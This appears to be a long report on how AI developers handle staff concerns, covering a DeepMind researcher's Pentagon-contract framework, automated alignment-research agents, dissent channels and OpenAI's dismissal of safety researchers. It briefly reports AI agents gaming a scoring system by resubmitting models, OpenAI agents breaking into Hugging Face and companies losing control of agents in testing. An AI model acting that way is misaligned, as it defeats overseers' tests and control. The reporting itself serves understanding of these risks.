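Later that month, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, without separate limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Turner moved to DeepMind's internal discussion channel, where a message urging the company to hold firm drew more than 125 heart reactions. He knew that some senior people read the channel, so he could put arguments in front of them without presuming to advise them directly. Colleagues could also see from the channel that they were not alone. He noted who had reacted and privately invited them to sign a petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that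 crossed certain red lines. About 250 people signed within a day or two.

In March, senior managers kept telling him that the leadership would not accept such terms. He wrote a memo explaining why he expected the leadership to accept them, but as far as he could tell, it persuaded none of the managers.

He then used vacation days to write a 25-page framework. It set two standards for contracts with military and other coercive government bodies. The first ruled out using the company's AI to select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. The second ruled out using it to turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Turner tried to make this tolerable to likely opponents by giving the cloud business two of the seven seats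 and letting the body delay a deal by at most ten days. The company's leadership could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose that it had done so. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft, and one of them called it "actually pretty good".

Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner spent a week trying to send the framework up through management, and on 1 April he messaged Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework.

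Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues. He met them about a week later, and they seemed enthusiastic but told him not to expect an answer for months. He went back to the senior pair, and one asked him to return with updates as the situation developed. Turner replied that there might not be much time, and asked them to decide whether Hassabis should look at the framework again. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. Neither responded.

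On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed the contract, which allows "any lawful government purpose". According to The Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, it also states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Turner learned of the deal from a Signal group at 11:45 pm.

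In response to Turner's account, a Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian report on the interview. This is compatible with everything Turner describes, including the enthusiastic meeting with the junior staff. In Antena 3's report, the spokesperson doesn't say whether anyone finished evaluating the framework.

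On his account, getting the proposal to the top was easier than one might expect. A research scientist sent the head of the laboratory a message out of the blue, and the head of the laboratory answered. The trouble started with the referral. Hassabis named two people, so each could reasonably leave the matter to the other, and the junior staff who did discuss it had no authority to settle it. Nobody had set a date. The months they needed might have been normal for a policy review, but Google was negotiating the contract at the time and signed it less than four weeks after Turner's message to Hassabis. And because nobody owed him an answer, he could not tell a slow yes from a quiet no. (His own framework would have given its review body a ten-day limit. The channel through which he proposed it had none.)

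### Whether the proposal lost on its merits

Google's leaders may have understood what Turner wanted and decided against it. They had reasons to do so. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms, while Anthropic refused and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", ordering defence contractors to stop using its products within six months. Google had also removed its commitments against weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. Turner's standards would have reversed a policy little more than a year old. He concedes that the Pentagon would have refused them, but thinks Google could then have turned down the deal.

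Google was capable of refusing military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes. Google's official explanation was a lack of resources. At least one channel for ethical objections, a formal review of a particular project, therefore seems to have worked that winter.

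Still, Turner's proposal had two parts, and the case against one doesn't apply to the other. The contract standards needed the Pentagon's agreement. Google could have set up the review body and the yearly report on its own, though secrecy rules would have limited what the body could see. In his message to Hassabis, Turner pointed out that the company could consider the standards separately. Google's leaders must have considered whether to accept the Pentagon's terms. There is no public sign that anybody with authority considered the review body, and Turner's unanswered request for a decision either way suggests that nobody did. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he doesn't know about.

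Most likely, then, Google rejected the policy without properly considering the document. If so, a duty to reply would probably not have stopped the contract, but it might have led Google to explain in a sentence why it did not want a review body. Turner could then have responded while there was still time. He could also have stopped waiting for the policy staff and tried someone else.

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, also complained about the lack of a definite answer. She told Bloomberg that the company had responded to worried staff by encouraging them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she has since resigned over the military contracts. She and Turner were on the same side of the dispute, so her account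 is not a neutral check on his.

A petition can make employees harder to ignore, but it doesn't oblige the company to act. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the contract. In April, more than 600 of its nearly 195,000 employees signed a letter asking it to refuse classified work, but Google was evidently able to ignore them.

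The campaign's clearest effect came from outside the company's channels. Turner recruited Dean and several others to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, and The New York Times then reported that the Google signatures had made some officials more wary of relying on the company. This caused a delay at most, but no memo or forum post in Turner's account had as visible an effect.

Requiring an answer to every message would soon make crowding worse, because people would send more messages. A narrower rule seems manageable, under which anyone an executive asks to evaluate a proposal must give a decision and a reason by a set date. Some public advisory bodies have a much stronger version of this rule, a legal right to a reply.

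Turner's route also depended heavily on who held which job. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who answers directly to Google's chief executive. Dean left to found a company, and Google told reporters that the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). An employee with a similar proposal today would have to start again with different people. The framework had the same weakness because Turner had deliberately made the chief scientist the one person everyone else had to trust. Dean, who held that job, left within five months of their lunch.

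### When ideas become cheap

Turner gave up part of his holiday to write one proposal, whereas AI agents wrote up 1,601 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The study, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August, tested whether agents could find ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. It covered ten kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

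Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by training on test data. If the method passed, the agent used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) and checked that it had not lost general ability. The score went to a shared forum, and the agent started on its next idea.

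This channel for proposals had nearly everything that Turner's lacked. Each paper had a designated reader, went through a fixed procedure, and received either a score or a rejection. The forum also seems to have been useful, because its readers could act at once on what they read. In a trial on flattery, agents without the forum closed about 17 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23 per cent for agents with it, although this comparison rests on single runs.

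The best methods reduced all ten behaviours and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Agents performed no differently when given a human idea to start from.

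The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans each submitted one idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Anthropic reports in its summary that, for deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. The figure for people is the average of six researchers' proposals, and the agents' method did only 20 per cent better than the best of them.

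The agents' ideas were also rather similar. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach already common in the literature. When the researchers had an AI judge reject methods that weren't novel enough, the winning methods became much more novel. In realistic simulated conversations, the novel winner reduced power-seeking much more than the usual winner did, but reduced flattery less. A very large supply of ideas can therefore lack variety unless somebody selects for it.

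A high score in an experiment doesn't settle whether to adopt an idea. In Anthropic's earlier *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on a way for weak models to supervise stronger ones and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. When Anthropic tried the best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea, in a simple way. It still concluded that the main bottleneck in this kind of research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

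For a company in that position, more proposals can lead to worse decisions. In the earlier worked example, a single reviewer read 100 proposals and adopted 16 good ideas and 24 bad ones. Suppose the reviewer has time for only 100 a month, and easier drafting now brings in 1,000, of which 50 are good, more than twice as many as before. The reviewer reads 100 chosen at random and adopts 4 good ideas, a quarter as many as before, and about 28 bad ones.

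An automatic test that passes nine in ten good ideas and one in ten bad ones would cut the 1,000 proposals to 140. Reviewers who read 100 of those would adopt about 26 good ideas and 20 bad ones, which is more good ideas and fewer bad ones than they would adopt from the original 100 proposals. All these figures are invented, but which approach gives better results depends mainly on whether the company has a test that can tell good ideas from bad.

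There is now at least a rough test for some safety ideas. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and their paper's title includes the words "well-characterized". A version on Anthropic's alignment blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The choice of test still matters, because agents that optimised for a single benchmark found nothing that carried over to others. The researchers also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

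Having many ideas is more dangerous when there is no good way to test them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated researchers could therefore produce convincing work with errors that nobody notices, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The company would then make false acceptances and feel confident about them.

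A benchmark could not have scored Turner's framework, because whether Google should have a review body for military contracts depends on judgements about law, politics and the company's future behaviour. Most proposed rule changes depend on similar judgements, so people will still need to read them, and AI tools make them easier to write. Until recently, a policy director who received 25 careful pages could infer that somebody had thought the matter worth several days' work. A director who receives ten such documents a week, any of which a colleague might have generated in an afternoon, has less reason to open them. If Piezunka and Dahlander's result carries over to employees, the proposals that directors do read will mostly be about things they already had in mind.

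## Speaking up, staying silent and protected channels

Alex Turner signed his name to every message he sent to Google's executives, and he kept writing for about two months after the first executive failed to reply. Many employees with a concern never raise it. Researchers use the term "voice" for raising a concern or suggestion with someone who could act on it. People mostly stay silent because they fear the consequences for themselves or expect that speaking up won't change anything.

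In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) described how a whole workforce can come to share these beliefs. In their theory (the paper reports no new data), the process starts with managers who dislike bad news about their own work. They also tend to assume that staff are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy, so they keep decisions at the top and rarely ask for criticism. Employees tell one another what happened to the last person who complained, so a newcomer can learn to keep quiet before anyone has rebuffed them.

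Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent remembered at least one time when they felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a boss. Their most common reason was that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. About a quarter said that speaking up would have been pointless, and slightly fewer mentioned punishment. The sample is too small to make much of the exact shares. But if people worry mainly about their reputation, a ban on retaliation will help only a little, since no policy can stop a manager from thinking less of someone who speaks up.

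Some of the fear comes from habits people bring from earlier jobs. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) began with interviews at a large technology company and identified five unspoken rules that employees followed without testing them. Employees believed that they should not criticise something the boss might have created, speak without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. They also believed that speaking up damages careers. In later surveys, people who held these beliefs more strongly kept quiet more often, even after adjusting for other influences. The belief about solid data is probably the most harmful for AI safety, because the first sign of a new danger is often a vague impression, like that of the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

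### Speaking up and getting nowhere

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Their names are not public, but the journalists saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than most accounts of private warnings. A spokesperson said that OpenAI takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

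The two employees at least got an answer, but it gave their colleagues a reason to think that warnings achieve little. Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before the end of 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with competitors. An executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026, according to the Reuters report, which The Indian Express carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. An employee who had complained in 2022 might reasonably conclude that it took the breach to persuade the company.

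Employees who stay silent because they fear retaliation need different remedies from those who expect to be ignored. Anonymity protects the first group but does nothing for the second, and it can make matters worse because nobody can ask an anonymous sender questions. A duty to reply helps employees who expect to be ignored, but it does little to reassure someone who fears a bad performance review for speaking up.

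### Edmondson's hospitals and work teams

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, compared eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected drug errors in those whose staff rated their nurse manager and teamwork more highly. She had expected the better-led units to make fewer errors. The highest rate was roughly ten times the lowest. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed and interviewed the staff and ranked the units by how openly people talked about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates. Edmondson concluded that the well-led units were probably more willing to report errors, and did not necessarily make more of them.

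Suppose one unit makes 20 errors and its staff report 70 per cent of them, while another makes 40 and its staff report 20 per cent. The hospital will record 14 errors in the first unit and 8 in the second. A director who rewarded low error counts would reward the more dangerous unit and teach the safer one to stop reporting. Edmondson studied only eight units, so she could not rule out that the well-led ones really did make more errors, for instance because their patients were sicker.

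Counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. According to DT Next, OpenAI has the most known cases of its models doing something alarming without instructions. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those figures could reflect worse practices, a more thorough search, or both. Similarly, a rival with few known incidents might be safer or might not have looked for them.

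Edmondson developed the idea of psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), defining it as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take risks with one another, such as admitting an error or asking for help. She studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company using interviews, observation and surveys. Members rated their agreement with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you", and people outside each team who used or oversaw its work rated its performance. Teams with more psychological safety showed more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback, discussing errors and trying things out. They also performed better, and their learning behaviour seemed to explain why. A team's confidence that it could do its job did not predict learning behaviour once Edmondson took psychological safety into account.

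These were correlations from a single company, and success may also make a team feel safer. The belief is also only about teammates, so a safety team whose members argue freely with one another may still have a head who is afraid to take their conclusions to senior management. Formal channels are supposed to help with that.

### Three channels outside the AI industry

The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats thought their superiors had ignored or suppressed criticism of the Vietnam War. Any American employee of the department can send a message disagreeing with a substantive foreign policy. The Policy Planning Staff, a small office that works for the Secretary of State, acknowledges the message and circulates it to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. Under the department's manual, the office must normally give a substantive reply within 30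 to 60 working days, and nobody may punish the sender. Complaints about fraud or misconduct go to the inspector general instead.

The State Department's Dissent Channel reliably gets dissent to senior officials, but there is less evidence that it changes policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not change his policy. In 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's travel ban. His press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go", which is unlikely to have encouraged others to use the channel. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the city could fall soon after American troops left. The administration announced evacuation flights for Afghan allies the next day, though it must have been planning them already, and Kabul fell a month later. These messages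 became public because somebody leaked them or talked to journalists. People are more likely to leak a message that failed, so the channel may work better than its famous cases suggest.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a more elaborate procedure for what it calls differing professional opinions. Before the agency issues a document, an employee who disagrees with it can refuse to concur, and managers must answer the objection in writing. Once the agency has adopted a position, the employee can submit a formal opinion on any technical, legal or policy question. A senior manager then appoints a panel, normally of three people who did not work on the decision, including one chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel interviews the employee and writes a report, and the manager decides and gives reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's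 top official below the commissioners. The NRC publishes a summary, and can publish the whole file if the employee wants.

Michael Peck, who had been an NRC inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment met its licence conditions for earthquakes on newly studied faults. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. Unlike Turner, he got a reasoned answer from people who had studied the question, and outsiders could read it and judge for themselves. A procedure run by the agency can still favour the agency, even with one panel member from the employee's list.

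Aviation's best-known channel, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), collects observations. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a chart and an air traffic clearance. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach some weeks earlier. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through ASRS.

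Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin attendants can send NASA a report describing what went wrong. Analysts read it and may telephone the sender for details. They remove the sender's name, return the identifying part of the form as proof of filing, and add the anonymous version to a public database. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or the industry. The FAA promises to waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed within ten days and meets a few other conditions, but this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

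The volume of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes if the recipient can't punish them and filing brings them some protection, but not how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA also warns against using the reports to estimate how common a problem is, since filing is voluntary. NASA cannot order an airline to change anything.

### The channels at AI developers

The public argument about speaking up at OpenAI began with the company's exit terms. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported for Vox that employees who left without agreeing not to disparage the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them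 and said it had never taken anyone's earned shares. That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegal, according to the Portland Press Herald (2024).

Current and former employees published an open letter in June 2024 asking AI companies for stronger protections, as The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) reported. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked whether OpenAI had the whistleblower channels and non-retaliation rules that it demanded of its suppliers.

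OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Employees can report suspected breaches of the law or company policy to managers, legal and compliance staff, or an anonymous hotline, and the policy forbids retaliation. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework, any employee may also use this route to raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company implements it. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance. Reports about that officer's conduct can go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

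California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The developer must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report.

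The right covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product designer or contractor who notices something worrying might not qualify, though other California laws protect employees who report illegal acts. The threshold for the danger is also high, since a catastrophic risk is defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

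| Channel | What people can raise | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| State Department Dissent Channel | Disagreement with a foreign policy | A substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days |
| NRC differing professional opinion | Disagreement on a technical, legal or policy question | A panel's review, a reasoned decision and an appeal |
| NASA reporting system | An unsafe event or condition | Proof of filing and some protection from penalties |
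| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Suspected breaches of law or policy, and concerns about carrying out the safety framework | Investigation and a ban on retaliation |
| Anthropic's noncompliance reports | Possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Investigation and a ban on retaliation |
| SB 53's internal channel | A specific danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules | Monthly updates on the investigation and response |

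The developers' channels mainly handle reports of violations, and SB 53 adds reports of one kind of serious danger. None of these channels suits an idea for improving safety when nobody has broken a rule. For example, a researcher might think that a monitoring tool would catch more misbehaviour with different training data. Reporting this as noncompliance would cast suspicion on the colleagues who built the tool, though they had done nothing wrong, and would send the idea to an investigator instead of an engineer. The channels would have been equally unsuitable for the testers' unease about GPT-4o and Turner's proposed review body.

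The NRC's procedure is the closest fit for such ideas, because the employee has to show only a professional disagreement. An AI developer would have to run it much faster. If a panel of three spent two weeks on each case and the company accepted ten cases a year, the work would take 60 person-weeks, a little more than one full-time job. It seems a company with thousands of employees could spare that time, if the procedure requires nothing else of people and is limited to disagreements that managers have already failed to resolve.

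### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks and that had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to avoid model designs that would make chain-of-thought monitoring harder. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

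The most detailed account of the three researchers' dismissal is a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, published an article on the design of OpenAI's Astra model. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

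The researchers say the reasons OpenAI gave them were brief and made little sense. Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

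Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered these points in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They said they were not The Information's source. They also said that Korbak had tried to follow the investigation's rules while the company was still writing them, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. According to the letter, Wang had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. She had opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

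OpenAI rejected their account on 9 October. Its research leaders wrote that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

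Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three after a leak investigation, that they had been outspoken about safety, or that at least two of them dealt with outside experts as part of their work. The dispute is over whether they passed on secrets, whether they broke rules that existed at the time, and why OpenAI dismissed them. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies leaking to reporters.

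OpenAI's account has some support. Disappearing messages on an unapproved app, though common in Silicon Valley, prevent an employer from checking what someone shared. Speaking up about safety was also not enough to get someone dismissed, since by the researchers' own count 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. However, signing something with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than arguing with executives about an auditor's access. OpenAI has also played down the specific reasons that have become public without naming the more serious breach. It may have good legal grounds for saying so little, but outsiders can't check a breach that it doesn't describe. Motives can also be mixed, since a manager who already finds an employee difficult may be quicker to interpret an ambiguous message as a betrayal.

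SB 53 might protect the researchers' internal warnings but not their conversations with outsiders. The law forbids retaliation against covered employees who report a qualifying danger to a manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate, to the state's attorney general or to a federal authority. It does not list outside groups such as METR. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

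The dispute was still going on in late November. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also complained that the company's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November, but the researchers consider the access far short of what Altman had promised, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

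In April 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. It was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said on a podcast that he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive, and that his memo to the board about weak security had also counted against him. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. Balesni's account of the material he shared in 2026 is very similar to Aschenbrenner's.

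### Why unclear rules silence other people

Employees who stayed at OpenAI have to decide what they can safely do without knowing which account is right. An employee who thinks it 80 per cent likely that the company is telling the truth still sees a one in five chance that it dismissed people for ordinary safety work. Even if the company is right, she doesn't know what the breach was, so she can't tell how close her own behaviour comes to it. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that if last month's normal conduct is now a reason for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

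Even a small risk of dismissal can keep an employee silent. Suppose she holds $2 million in shares that she would lose if she left, and thinks that calling an outside expert carries a 1 per cent chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from calling is $20,000, while any benefit goes mostly to other people, so she probably won't call. With a clear rule, she would either make the call without worrying or take the question to someone she was allowed to ask.

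Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and no published survey of OpenAI's staff measures how widespread the fear is. But Morrison and Milliken's theory would predict such fear, because employees learn what is dangerous from one another's stories, and this one reached all of them within a day or two.

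OpenAI does have secrets to protect. In October 2026, federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to the Reuters report on its security. Some employees have argued for years that too many people at the company have access to too much information. Their proposals to restrict information are also safety ideas, and they conflict with the openness that the dismissed researchers want to preserve. A company can reasonably forbid employees to discuss unreleased model designs with outsiders. When Anthropic agreed to admit METR's staff, for example, it listed model architectures among the things employees should not share.

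A company can write such a rule without commenting on the people it has dismissed. The rule would need to list the off-limits subjects, the apps staff may use, and a person who can approve an exception the same day. OpenAI's next contact for an outside assessor will need this information before sending the first message. Without it, that person's safest choice is to tell the assessor as little as possible.

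## What high-reliability organisations do, and whether AI developers can copy it

A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. One reason seems to be that a junior employee who notices something wrong can often act without first persuading several managers. Recent AI safety papers borrow from the theory of these organisations, which grew out of research in workplaces very unlike an AI company.

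The research began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Karlene Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues had noticed a growing number of catastrophes with organisational causes. They decided to study organisations that seemed likely to fail but hadn't. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the national air traffic control system, and Diablo Canyon, the nuclear plant whose earthquake safety Michael Peck later disputed. The researchers knew too little about these organisations to write useful questionnaires, so they relied on intensive case studies.

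Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts followed two aircraft carriers under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea, and described them in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). The crews were young, and almost everyone moved on within about 40 months. No manual explained how the whole ship worked. Newcomers learned from long-serving petty officers and constant training, and the researchers likened the ship to "one gigantic school".

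### Stopping a landing

A jet landing on a carrier stops by hooking a cable across the deck. Four engines control the resistance of the cables, and separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight of the incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen as the crew repeat the settings. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners hardly followed the words until something broke the routine, and then reacted almost instantly. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier *Enterprise*, with about a million separate settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft.

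On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flying immediately, without asking anyone, if he sees a danger. His superiors may review and criticise his decision afterwards, but they won't penalise him for being wrong. If he was right, they will often congratulate him in public.

According to Roberts, decisions on a carrier follow rank in routine work, but in an emergency or during intense flying they pass to whoever knows most about the problem, even if that person is quite junior. Officers plan the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, and a superior settles the plan by direct order only if they deadlock, which is rare. Rochlin and colleagues thought the formal hierarchy made this informality possible, because everyone's rank was settled and people had less reason to compete over it.

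Letting anyone stop the work produces many false alarms, as in the earlier example of five reviewers. An aircraft carrier can tolerate them because an aircraft that doesn't land can usually fly round and try again. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that sailors can abort a landing, which leaves the aircraft in a safe state, but can't order one. Aborting a landing is less safe at busy airports, where pilots who did so have come close to hitting aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

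### Weick and Sutcliffe's five principles

In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) condensed what researchers had seen on carriers and in similar workplaces into five principles.

| Principle | A practice that carries it | Effect on a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report errors and near misses, and colleagues study them | A small oddity gets attention before anyone can show damage |
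| Reluctance to simplify | Managers welcome sceptics, and worry when an event looks familiar | Nobody can dismiss the warning by filing it under a known heading |
| Sensitivity to operations | Leaders stay in close touch with the people doing the work | The warning arrives while the problem is still small |
| Commitment to resilience | Crews rehearse emergencies and keep people in reserve | Somebody has the skill and the time to respond |
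| Deference to expertise | The decision moves to the person who knows most, whatever their rank | The warning passes through fewer levels |

The third principle depends on psychological safety, since leaders can't stay in touch with problems that people are afraid to mention.

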